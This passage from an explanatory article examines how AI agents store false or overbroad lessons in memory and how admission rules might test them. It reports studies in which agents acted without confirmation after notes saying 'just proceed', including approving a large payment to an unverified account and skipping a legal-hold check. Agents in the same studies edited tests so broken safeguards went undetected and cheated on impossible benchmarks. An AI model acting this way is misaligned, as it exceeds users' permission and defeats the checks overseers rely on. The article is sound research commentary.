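| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
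| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

By the criteria set in advance, the note helped three of the six models and the single instruction helped five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Grok 4.7 made fewer wrong choices with the note than with the single instruction, so the better remedy may depend on the model.

One of Mistral Large 4's lessons complied with the note but still caused harm. The better tool for a database job had failed because another process was holding a lock. The model did not call the choice of tool a mistake, but it recommended switching immediately after such an error, even if the first tool had the better record. The lesson's reader started the next run with the worse tool, citing the earlier error. The note asks about the original decision, so it may do little to stop a writer from adding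 a recovery plan that the next reader misapplies.

The single instruction used neutral wording and gave permission to recommend no change, so its benefit could come from either or both.

Either remedy could also make an agent worse at learning from real problems. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so "change nothing" was always the right lesson about the choice of tool. Nakayashiki did not test lasting failures, such as an expired password or a service that had closed for good, which a writer with the same instruction might also dismiss as bad luck.

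One memory system already includes a similar warning. The lesson-writing prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tells the model not to write a failure lesson just because a sound action got an unhelpful response, or a success lesson just because a poor action got a useful one. It also allows the model to write no lesson. On 720 tasks, GPT-5.5 gave correct final answers 73.2% of the time with this system's memory and 68.1% without it.

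Those figures do not show whether the warning works, because the experiment used the same warning throughout. It compared lessons from successes, lessons from failures, both together, and no memory. The test environment also returned a recorded answer to every correct call, so a correct call could not fail by chance.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The main result is unlikely to come from selective reporting. Before the main run, Nakayashiki froze the plan, tasks, prompts and analysis code, published them, and had them timestamped. The program had to verify the public copy before it could call a model. The main run took place once, on 9 October 2026, and its complete records are public. Earlier trial runs had shaped the design, but the main run used new tasks.

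The study has a single author, and language models did most of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 searched the literature, helped choose the question, designed and ran the experiment, and drafted the paper. GPT-6.1 Sol criticised the design and the results. No outside human had reviewed the study when the paper appeared.

These two models are also among the three that showed no effect. They could not have influenced the scoring, because a fixed rule compared the tool each reader named with the log. But a model that helps write or revise the prompts may find them easier to interpret than other models do. A replication with prompts written by people, or by one of the more affected models, would address that concern.

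A separate language-model agent rewrote the analysis from the published plan and matched all 3,480 numbers it recomputed. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the agent used the same answers, so its check doesn't replace a new run. Nobody has repeated the experiment, and each model answered only once for each combination of task, previous run and memory item.

The tasks were narrow. All 256 came from 16 templates, and the reader had to choose one of two tools, whereas real agents can test a tool, look for an outage notice or ask someone. The experiment also doesn't show how often real agents make a sound choice that fails by chance. Each reader saw one lesson, once, so the results don't cover a memory in which dozens of such lessons accumulate.

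The readers probably did better than many working agents would, because they could check every lesson against a log of hundreds of recorded runs. Even so, some followed the lesson. An agent without such a log has much less reason to doubt what it wrote. In an early trial, Nakayashiki tested a reader that had only the lesson, but dropped it after an audit found that its choices reflected the order in which the prompt listed the tools.

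## From one case to a general rule, and what the rule does once stored

A lesson is useful only if it applies beyond the episode it came from. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects an agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent concludes that the user wants the day before the month. Three corrections make that a fair rule. But agents often write a rule after one episode, and whether it applies elsewhere then depends on whether it keeps the conditions of that episode, such as the kind of file involved or how much was at stake.

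### How a lesson loses its conditions

The model that writes a lesson can leave out a condition that limits when it applies. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. The agent asked for confirmation, and the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent then saved a note that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and added "Just proceed." In a later session, the user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied it without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

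An agent reading a lesson can also overlook a condition that the writer kept. After a user told Claude Opus 4.7 to delete a scheduled job without confirming, the agent noted that it should skip safety checks "unless there's a real blocker". It later had to apply rules for deleting old files from cloud storage. An optional test would have revealed that the files included eleven years of correspondence under a legal preservation order. The agent ran that test every time without the note but never with the note in its prompt, so it didn't check whether the exception applied.

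This note was also too broad, so its writer was partly at fault. The failed backup in Nakayashiki's experiment is more purely a reading error, because the lesson was limited to "the same run" and its reader applied it to a new run.

### Six models with and without memory

Both examples come from a study of five Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model first did small chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask. It then finished the chore and wrote a note. A fresh session of the same model received the note, the full transcript of the chore, or no memory. That session carried out a simulated task in which acting without asking could do serious harm. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10, and those of the later tasks at a median of 9.

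In another experiment, the models first repaired ten outdated software tests. Each time, the program was correct and read-only, but its test still checked for the old behaviour, so changing the test was the right repair. The models then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Liang and colleagues counted how often a model changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect.

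| | Unsafe action: no memory | Transcript | Note | Defect hidden: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol hid defects in 36% of episodes without memory and in 96% with its notes. When the Claude models hid a defect, they usually rewrote the test's expected result to match the faulty one. This kind of edit had been the correct repair in the earlier tasks. Anyone who later fixed the safeguard would see the test fail.

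Each model's defect figures come from only six sets of notes, so they are rough. Claude Opus 4.8 hid 41% of defects after ten repairs but 18% after fifteen.

In the original episodes, the users had given permission and the tests were outdated, so the agents had no chance outcome or false cause to misread. The study therefore measures how far a sound lesson spreads beyond its case. It does not estimate how often agents form superstitious lessons. A superstitious lesson could spread in the same way, and it would also be wrong about the case it came from.

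The rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use either. Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that lay outside each memory's proper scope, and loaded the memory automatically. Their prompt also asked the agent to keep a note about the user "to help them in future sessions", which encourages it to write a lasting rule. Some of the users' replies, such as "you don't need to keep asking me", could reasonably be read as lasting preferences.

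### Separating errors of writing from errors of reading

Liang and colleagues compare the situations that an episode justifies with those that the stored text covers. Let $S_H$ be the set of situations in which the original episode justifies the action, and $S_m$ the set that the text covers. The writer has made an error if the text covers a situation that the episode does not justify:

$$S_m \setminus S_H \neq \varnothing$$

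Suppose the agent acts on its memory in an unjustified situation $x$. If $x$ is in $S_m$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. If $x$ is outside $S_m$, the agent made a reading error by going beyond what the note covered.

A transcript keeps all the original conditions, so any unsafe action it causes counts as a reading error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such errors in about a third of episodes. Claude Opus 4.8 acted unsafely as often with the transcript as with its own note, which suggests that its errors on those tasks came mainly from reading. When the safeguards were broken, however, it hid 41% of defects using notes and 1% using transcripts, so writing the notes evidently mattered there.

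The difference between the two columns is an inexact measure of writing errors, because a note is shorter than a transcript and looks more like an instruction, so an agent might follow it more closely even if its scope were right. Liang and colleagues also had a model judge rate the scope of 599 notes from 0 (permission to do one thing once) to 4 (general permission that covers irreversible actions). The judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

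Broad wording was a poor predictor of harm, so checking the text of a lesson is a weak safeguard. In one comparison, notes rated 2 or lower for breadth led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, and notes rated 4 did so in 86%. The lower-rated notes were not perfectly scoped, since even a rating of 2 was one level above the typical instruction. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, and its notes still increased unsafe actions.

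### Whether stronger models do worse

In ImpossibleBench, a set of software tasks, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The notes from legitimate test repairs raised the cheating rate more in stronger models, with one exception. The increase was 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8, which went from 29% to 74%. Fable 5, the strongest of the five, barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

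Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers counted unfinished runs. A run that reached the 300-message limit counted as honest, and memory changed how many runs finished. Among finished runs, Opus 4.7 cheated 88% of the time without notes and 95% with them, so most of its increase came from finishing more often. For Opus 4.8, the rate among finished runs rose from 60% to 95%, which is a real change in behaviour. On the tasks that called for confirmation, the newer models in each family were safer with notes than the older ones. A stronger model may be better at noticing that a note doesn't apply, or better at carrying out what the note recommends, and the results include examples of both.

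### Keeping the episodes instead

If summarising an episode removes its conditions, an agent could keep the record of the episode instead of a summary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, compared the two approaches on a stream of grid puzzles. After 400 rounds, GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of test puzzles when its memory held the original records and 43.2% when it had repeatedly rewritten them into lessons. Much of the drop came from building on earlier lessons. The model solved 70.0% when it could only add new lessons, without seeing the old ones as it wrote.

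Zhang and colleagues also describe lessons that no longer stated when they applied. Advice from household tasks that only required moving an object misled the agent on tasks that required cleaning the object first. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, deleting one stored routine raised the success rate, because the routine had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought something.

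Raw records don't always work better than written lessons. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, a method that writes lessons did best with two of the four models tested. Records also take up far more of the prompt, and an agent that works for months can't reread all of them.

An agent can also copy a record's mistakes without writing any lesson. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, agents often produce nearly the same output as before. Errors in old records then spread to new ones. In the nightly export example, the record of one lucky success with tool B could lead the agent to choose tool B again, even without a lesson.

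### Agents that copy records and ignore rules

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what is in their memories by damaging the memories and measuring what changed. They tested four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with at least ten models on nine benchmarks. They emptied the raw records, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed rules, altered key details, or replaced the rules with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

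Damaging the raw records usually lowered success substantially, while damaging the rules often made little difference. The same gap appeared in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This can't be only because the records drew attention away from the rules, since ReasoningBank stores only rules, and replacing its lessons with irrelevant advice or symbols also had little effect. Yet removing the lessons altogether lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, so some of their benefit must come from something other than the advice, perhaps the mere presence of a block of text.

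On some tasks, neither the stored rules nor the stored records mattered. With ExpeL, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on one set and 48 of 100 on another. No matter how Zhao and colleagues damaged the rules or records, the scores stayed between 62 and 65 on the first set and between 43 and 48 on the second. Chance could explain differences that small, and the model probably relied on facts it had learned in training.

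A success rate is only an indirect test of whether an agent follows a rule, because an agent that follows a rule to reload every page succeeds just as often as one that doesn't. ReasoningBank's results also vary from run to run, which can hide small effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen3 models on household tasks. The rules contributed little, the raw records somewhat more, and the current episode most of all.

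Rules could still mislead an agent. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, they attributed 45% of these failures to distraction from the user's goal, 32% to wrong assumptions about the page and 23% to premature conclusions. Some of these failures were probably due to ordinary variation between runs, not the lessons.

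These findings seem to conflict with *The Memory Trap*, in which notes usually affected behaviour more than transcripts did, but the two studies used different kinds of advice. "Does not want to be asked for confirmation" is a specific instruction that an agent can follow in a single decision, and Liang and colleagues measured that decision directly. Lessons in ReasoningBank are often general strategies that a capable model may already know, and Zhao and colleagues mostly measured whether the whole task succeeded. "Never use tool A" is much more like the confirmation note than a general strategy, so agents will probably follow it more often than Zhao and colleagues' results suggest.

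### When a false lesson does no harm

The average loss from a false lesson is roughly

$$L = r f c$$

where $r$ is the share of runs in which the lesson reaches the prompt, $f$ is the share of those runs in which it changes what the agent does, and $c$ is the loss each time. In the export example, choosing tool B instead of tool A costs 25 successful exports in every 100, so $c$ is 0.25. If the lesson is always in the prompt and changes the agent's choice 10% of the time, the agent loses 2.5 exports in every 100. If it changes the choice 80% of the time, the agent loses 20.

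A false lesson is harmless when any of the three quantities is zero, which happens if the harness never retrieves the lesson, the reader disregards it, or following it doesn't worsen the result. In Nakayashiki's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 made no wrong choices after reading the lessons it had drawn from bad luck, so those lessons did no measurable damage.

However, a low $f$ is an unreliable protection. An agent that pays little attention to any rule will ignore sound rules along with false ones. $f$ can also rise if a developer keeps the stored lessons but switches to a model that follows them more closely.

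### Rules that prevent their own refutation

A lesson such as "Never use tool A" lasts because following it prevents the episodes that would refute it. This is the hot stove effect in written form. One example is Du's agent that stops making a call it believes always fails. The more strictly an agent follows such a lesson, the longer the false belief survives.

Suppose the agent follows the rule on a share $f$ of nights and uses tool A on the others. About 20 runs of tool A would usually be enough to show that its success rate is well above tool B's 60%, because the standard error around 85% is then eight points. The agent needs on average

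$$\frac{20}{1-f}$$

nights to collect them. If it obeys 10% of the time, that takes about 22 nights. At 80% it takes 100, and at 99% it takes 2,000, or about five and a half years. An agent that always obeys never collects the evidence. Disobedience helps only if the harness or a model later compares the results with the rule, which neither Agent Workflow Memory nor ReasoningBank is designed to do.

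Meanwhile, the agent may collect what looks like support for the rule. Tool B works on 60% of nights, so an agent that follows the rule for 20 nights succeeds about 12 times. After each success, the lesson writer could record that avoiding tool A had worked. The memory would then contain about a dozen versions of a belief the agent had never tested.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this kind of copying with facts. They gave a model ten records about an invented company, nine of which had one wrong digit in a financial figure. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. No records were deleted, and no outside evidence was added.

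If $f$ now stands for the false share of the store, $n$ for the number of records and $g$ for the chance that the next answer is false, the expected change in the false share at each step is about

$$\frac{g - f}{n}$$

The share of false records in the store therefore grows whenever the model repeats the error at a rate higher than that share. If 60 of 100 records are false and the model has an 80% chance of giving a false answer, the false share rises on average by about 0.2 percentage points per step.

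Across 220 runs with five models, more than half of the stored records ended up false in 173 runs, less than a third in 39, and a share in between in only eight. Several runs ended with at least 157 of 160 records false, close to the maximum of 159, since one true record always remained. The first few answers usually decided the outcome, though Chen and colleagues could not explain why. In a smaller test with stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled its store with the false figure in all 20 runs.

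The share of stores that the error took over changed by as much as 50 percentage points when the system retrieved records by similarity instead of at random. The experiment is also an analogy for a ban on a tool, because Chen and colleagues' agents only answered questions. An agent that sometimes breaks a ban receives real evidence about the tool, but these agents never received such evidence.

Periodically summarising the memory would not reliably remove the false ban, because summaries tend to keep what appears often. Du warns that three rounds of summarising could erase an instruction the user gave only once, never to call the production database directly. A false rule against tool A that appears in a dozen lessons would be much more likely to survive.

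## Requiring confirmation before a lesson is kept

Once a false rule is in memory, an agent can keep writing new versions of it. An admission rule is meant to prevent this by requiring evidence before the harness stores or keeps a lesson. Better instructions for the lesson writer, and programs that extract the failed action, reduce the number of false lessons but do not test the ones that remain. Ding and colleagues, who surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory, call validation "the missing gate" and found more research on accumulating and retrieving memories than on controlling them. Several systems from 2026 have such a gate, but most accept something weaker than a test as confirmation.

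### Counting successes

The simplest admission rule keeps a lesson if the next $k$ episodes that use it all succeed. Suppose the lesson is worthless, meaning that it changes nothing. The agent then goes on succeeding at its usual rate $p$, and the lesson passes with probability

$$p^k$$

If an agent usually succeeds 70% of the time, a worthless lesson will pass a test of three straight successes 34% of the time. If the agent usually succeeds 90% of the time, the lesson will pass even a test of five straight successes 59% of the time. Successes are therefore weaker evidence for a lesson when the agent already succeeds often. Even a harmful lesson can pass. "Use tool B for exports" would pass a three-night test 22% of the time, because tool B succeeds on 60% of nights.

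Requiring more successes in a row before keeping a lesson removes good lessons along with bad ones. Suppose a lesson writer produces 100 candidate lessons for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Ten of the lessons would each raise the agent's success rate to 80%, and the other 90 would have no effect.

| Admission rule | Episodes per lesson | Useful lessons kept (of 10) | Worthless lessons kept (of 90) |
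|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Three successes in a row | up to 3 | 5 | 31 |
| Ten successes in a row | up to 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Compare 290 episodes with the lesson and 290 without | 580 | 8 | 2 |

Success is only slightly more likely with a useful lesson (80%) than with a worthless one (70%), so a single success is weak evidence that a lesson is useful. Under the three-success rule, about six of every seven lessons in memory are worthless. The ten-success rule keeps few worthless lessons but loses nine of the ten useful ones.

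### The price of a proper comparison

The last row of the table uses comparison runs, which are episodes without the lesson. If the success rates are $p_1$ without it and $p_2$ with it, the number of episodes each group needs is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 means that a worthless lesson will appear to make a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 70% and 80%, the formula gives about 290 episodes in each group. An agent that runs one export a night would need about 19 months to fill both groups.

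Testing many lessons creates another problem. If each worthless lesson has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The comparison in the table is somewhat stricter, because half of its false alarms would make the lesson look harmful instead of helpful. If 20 useless lessons are tested this way, the chance that at least one looks helpful is 40%. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate among the 20 lessons, which raises the number of episodes needed to about 550 in each group.

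### Cheaper ways to test

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so large effects take far fewer runs to detect. Distinguishing tool A's 85% from tool B's 60% takes about 46 runs of each, and the export log already holds 200.

One counterexample is enough to refute a lesson that a step is necessary. If an agent believes that a form works only after it reloads the page, a single successful submission without reloading disproves this. Testing the weaker claim that reloading sometimes helps would still take hundreds of episodes.

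A harness can also run each task twice, once with the lesson and once without. Tasks with the same result both times say nothing about the lesson, so only the others count. If $D$ is the share of tasks whose result differs and $d$ is the gain in the success rate, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose that in every 100 tasks, the lesson turns 15 failures into successes and five successes into failures. $D$ is then 0.20 and $d$ is 0.10, so 155 pairs are enough, which takes 310 episodes instead of 580. The saving depends on how repeatable the results are on each task. Ye and colleagues' WebArena figures imply that two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on about 15% of tasks, which is low enough to allow a saving of this size. If every result were an independent draw with the same chance of success, pairing would save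 nothing.

Another economy is to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, works like this when a long record has already established the usual 70%:

1. The harness starts a running number at 1.
2. After each success with the lesson, it multiplies the number by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. After each failure, it multiplies by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.
3. It keeps the lesson if the number reaches 32 and discards it if the number falls to about 0.2.

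Wald's test discards a lesson if the first four episodes fail, and keeps one only after at least 26 successes. On average it takes about 50 episodes to decide on a worthless lesson and 95 on a useful one, compared with about 150 for a fixed-length test against the same known rate. Its thresholds have to allow for constant checking, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Someone who applies an ordinary 5% test at five points during an experiment, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of one. Wald's test also assumes that the old 70% success rate still holds. If the tasks have become easier, a worthless lesson will look useful.

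Withholding the lesson at random avoids that assumption. Before each relevant episode, the harness tosses a coin to decide whether to include the lesson in the prompt, so the episodes with and without it come from the same period and the same mix of tasks. The comparison uses the agent's ordinary work and needs no extra episodes. If the harness tosses a separate coin for each lesson, the same 580 episodes can test 20 lessons at once, provided the lessons don't depend much on one another.

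Withholding a lesson to test it means the agent sometimes works without good advice. If the lesson raises the success rate by ten percentage points, withholding it for 290 episodes loses about 29 successes. Withholding it in only one episode out of ten reduces the loss to about 18 successes but lengthens the test to roughly 1,800 episodes. The harness also has to withhold every version of a lesson together. If the memory contains a dozen warnings against tool A, leaving out one will change nothing. All of them have to be left out to give the agent a chance to use tool A again, which the hot stove effect otherwise prevents.

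### Agreement between models

ExpeL's votes were an early attempt to use a model's judgement to confirm lessons. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* that an agent judges its own trajectories poorly because the same errors affect both its work and its assessment of that work. One of their agents kept trying to pay for a change to a flight booking with a travel certificate, which the rules did not allow. Its reasoning was consistent throughout, so an agent that reviews itself could store the attempt as a success.

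Their system, EDV (for execute, distil and verify), divides the work among three models:

1. Two models attempt the same task separately.
2. The third compares their trajectories and writes candidate lessons.
3. The first two vote on each lesson in the light of their own attempts. A lesson that both approve enters a memory that all the models share. A lesson that only one approves enters that model's private memory, and the harness discards the rest.

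The models were MiniMax-M2.1, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-4.7, and they swapped roles at random. On the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, EDV succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.9% for the best single model with ReasoningBank. Some of the gain came from a component that assigns each task to the model with the best record on similar tasks. Without it, EDV's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 88.6% to 86.6%. On the web tasks of Mind2Web, EDV chose the right step more often than the other methods but didn't complete the most tasks. It completed 4.8% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 5.6% for MiMo-V2-Flash with ReasoningBank.

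Zhu and colleagues also built the system up one part at a time on the retail tasks:

| Who attempts the task | Who writes the lesson | Who checks it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The same model | Nobody | 83.3% |
| One model | The same model | The same model | 83.2% |
| One model | The same model | Another model | 84.5% |
| Two models | One of the two | The two models | 85.9% |
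| Two models | A third model | The third model | 87.1% |
| Two models | A third model | The two models | 88.6% |

The single model did not benefit from checking its own lessons. Having the executors vote on lessons scored 1.5 points higher than having the third model check them, a difference of fewer than two of the 114 retail tasks. Having two attempts, and a separate model to compare them, seems to have mattered more. But the single-model versions always used MiniMax-M2.1, so the choice of models also contributed to the difference.

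A human audit gives more direct evidence that EDV stores better lessons. On a five-point scale, its lessons scored 4.41 for correctness and 0.51 for potential harm, compared with 3.72 and 1.08 for ReasoningBank's. False lessons can hurt performance. When Zhu and colleagues filled 10% of ReasoningBank's memory with plausible but false entries, its success rate on the retail tasks fell from 82.5% to 77.2%.

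### Why agreement is weaker than a test

A vote adds opinions about the episodes but no new episode. How much the opinions are worth depends on whether the voters make the same mistakes. If each of two models approves a false lesson with probability $a$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their votes, both approve it with probability

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)$$

When $a$ is 0.3, the chance is 9% if the votes are independent, about 20% if their correlation is 0.5, and 30% if the models always agree. In the last case, adding more voters does not lower the chance.

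Some correlation is likely, because developers train their models on overlapping collections of text. A new session of the same model has even more in common with the original session. Mint's *Claude can now 'dream'* describes a feature from Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which a grader assesses the agent's output in a separate session so that the agent's reasoning cannot sway it. The grader may still share beliefs that the agent acquired in training. Different models can also share errors. Asadolahi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 overrated many of the same answers as Claude Haiku 4.5.

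EDV's mixture of models only partly solves the problem. In the single-round tests of *Phantom Guardrails*, two of the five models never invented a rule violation, so a unanimous vote that included either would probably have blocked the false guard. Lessons from bad luck are harder to catch. In Nakayashiki's experiment, eight of the eleven models chose the worse tool at least occasionally after reading their own lesson from a chance failure. The eight included a model from every company tested, so a group of models from different companies could still approve such a lesson.

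EDV's voters can also agree on a wrong lesson because it matches what they saw. Suppose one model uses tool A for the nightly export and another uses tool B. On 9% of nights, tool A fails and tool B works. The third model then writes "use tool B", and both voters' experience supports it. Tool A works and tool B fails on 34% of nights, so the accumulated results would favour tool A almost four to one, but the voters judge each lesson from only one pair of attempts.

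### A score that stays with the lesson

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, have a model called the verifier score every trajectory before the harness stores anything from it. The verifier gives a mark from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions were valid and whether the experience would generalise. MemGuard converts each mark $v$ to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the four:

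$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{v_j - 1}{4}$$

In practice, the harness uses the probabilities that the verifier assigns to each mark instead of a single mark. If the average is close to the borderline or the marks vary too much, the verifier reads the trajectory again, once focusing on evidence and once on risk. A lesson becomes active only if $R$ is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60. Otherwise, the harness rejects it, holds it as provisional, or stores it as a warning.

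Marks of 5, 4, 4 and 2 give an average of 0.69, so the lesson would just miss the threshold. A lucky success with tool B might score higher. The export is complete, the record is consistent and the call was valid, so the verifier could reasonably give three marks of 5. Even with the lowest mark for generality, $R$ would be 0.75, and only the confidence score could then keep "use tool B" out of active memory.

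The scores remain attached to the lesson. They affect how highly the harness ranks it for later tasks, which of two conflicting lessons survives, and when a lesson goes into the archive. Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank and with a filter that applied the verifier once and threw its scores away. They used four models and four benchmarks, with five runs of each combination. These are the results on WebArena:

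| | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

MemGuard had the best average in all 16 combinations. Its lead over ReasoningBank remained statistically significant in all 16 after a correction that limits the share of false findings, and in seven after a stricter correction that limits the chance of any false finding. However, every method received the tasks in the same order, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments, changing the task order alone turned ReasoningBank's gain into a loss.

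Wang and colleagues conclude that one-time filtering is not the main source of the improvement. Their WebArena figures support this only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. With the other three models, the filter alone accounts for more than two thirds of MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank. Their results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, support the conclusion better. There, the filter added only 0.2 points with three of the four models, and the full system added 2.5 to 3.0.

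The verifier makes mistakes, but later checks catch some of them. A comparison with about 52,000 official benchmark results showed that the verifier accepted 9.3% of failed attempts as successes. In a trace of 60 wrongly accepted cases, the rest of the system stopped 38 before they reached active memory.

MemGuard can mark a lesson as provisional instead of keeping or rejecting it, but only active lessons and selected summaries enter the agent's ordinary prompts. A provisional lesson therefore has no results of its own and depends on later episodes to produce the same advice. The ranking of active lessons rewards successful reuse, but like RetroAgent's, it has no baseline, so a harmless superstition about an easy task could rank highly.

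### Matched runs and replayed records

Comparing a success with a failure is more informative when both runs faced the same difficulties. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 557 simulated services with working tools and databases, then made the tools unreliable by inserting errors at random. The errors were of the same kinds as the 24,510 they had found among 177,700 tool responses collected from other benchmarks. Nine models from five families attempted the tasks. An analyser model paired successes with failures on the same task and looked for recurring mistakes that it could turn into recovery rules. Each service had to supply pairs from at least five tasks. The process produced 1,170 rules.

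Requiring five tasks guards against rules based on one odd case. The pairing controls for the task and the general level of noise, but not necessarily for luck, because the harness draws the errors at random and a successful run may have received fewer or milder ones. A pair can also come from a strong model and a weak one, and the difference may then come from their abilities rather than the behaviour that the rule describes.

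Agent-Reflex uses the rules to train a model instead of storing them for it to read. In one step, the harness restores a failed episode to the moment just before its first mistake, adds the rule to the prompt and lets the model continue. The continuation becomes training data only if it completes the task. This tests the rule, but it requires only one success and no comparison run, so some useless rules will pass. The trained model, based on the small Qwen3-8B, averaged 58.6 across five tool-use benchmarks, and Dong and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier training methods. The score measures the whole training process, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,170 rules were true.

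Google's Dream-RSI saves money by testing new strategies on old results. Business Standard describes agents that make thousands of attempts at solving hard problems. The system records each decision and its outcome, turns the record into a simulator, and tests alternative strategies in it. It then uses the selected strategy in another round of real exploration. Google reported that Dream-RSI needed up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than one existing system, with equal or better discoveries in several settings.

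For the nightly export, a replay would take almost no work. In the log, runs that followed "avoid tool A" and used tool B succeeded 60% of the time, while runs that used tool A succeeded 85% of the time. The gap is nearly six standard errors, so the lesson fails the test immediately. The comparison is fair only if the two tools handled similar files. If an engineer had always sent the difficult files to tool B, the log would make tool B look worse than it is.

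A record provides evidence only about actions that an agent took. If the agent had avoided tool A from its first week, the record would contain too few runs with the tool to overturn the ban. Reusing one record to choose among many strategies also favours strategies that did well on it by luck, as Hu and Tang found with rewritten instructions. Dream-RSI's next round of real exploration provides some protection, because it produces new results that were not used to choose the strategy.

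### Checking notes against the log

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes dreaming, a process in which Claude reviews its notes between sessions to organise them and correct mistakes. The example comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player has to cross a cave called Mt. Moon from west to east to reach Cerulean City. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the research, Claude used a healing centre near the cave's western entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side. So each time Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain.

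The agent fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City. Anthropic's researchers then ran the dreaming process on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

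The false note was about a place, so the log contained the fact that refuted it. The same check would not catch a false lesson such as "avoid tool A", because tool A did fail that night. Only a comparison with other runs could show that the note blamed the wrong cause.

A longer history could supply some of that comparison. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced developers in May to dreaming, a scheduled review of past sessions and stored memories. According to Mint, a review can read up to 100 sessions. If half of them had run with a given lesson and half without, the review could reliably detect only an effect of about 20 percentage points or more. That would be enough to show the harm from a lesson that bans a much better tool, but not from a useless habit that slows the agent by a few seconds.

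Keeping fewer notes also makes them easier to check. After about 10,000 steps of the game, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files and one badge, the game's measure of progress, while Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Sonnet 3.7 once spent 17 consecutive steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Eric Thomas, a French technology writer, cautions that these were single games described by the models' developer. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so its progress is not evidence that a small memory helps.

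### Lessons that cannot wait for confirmation

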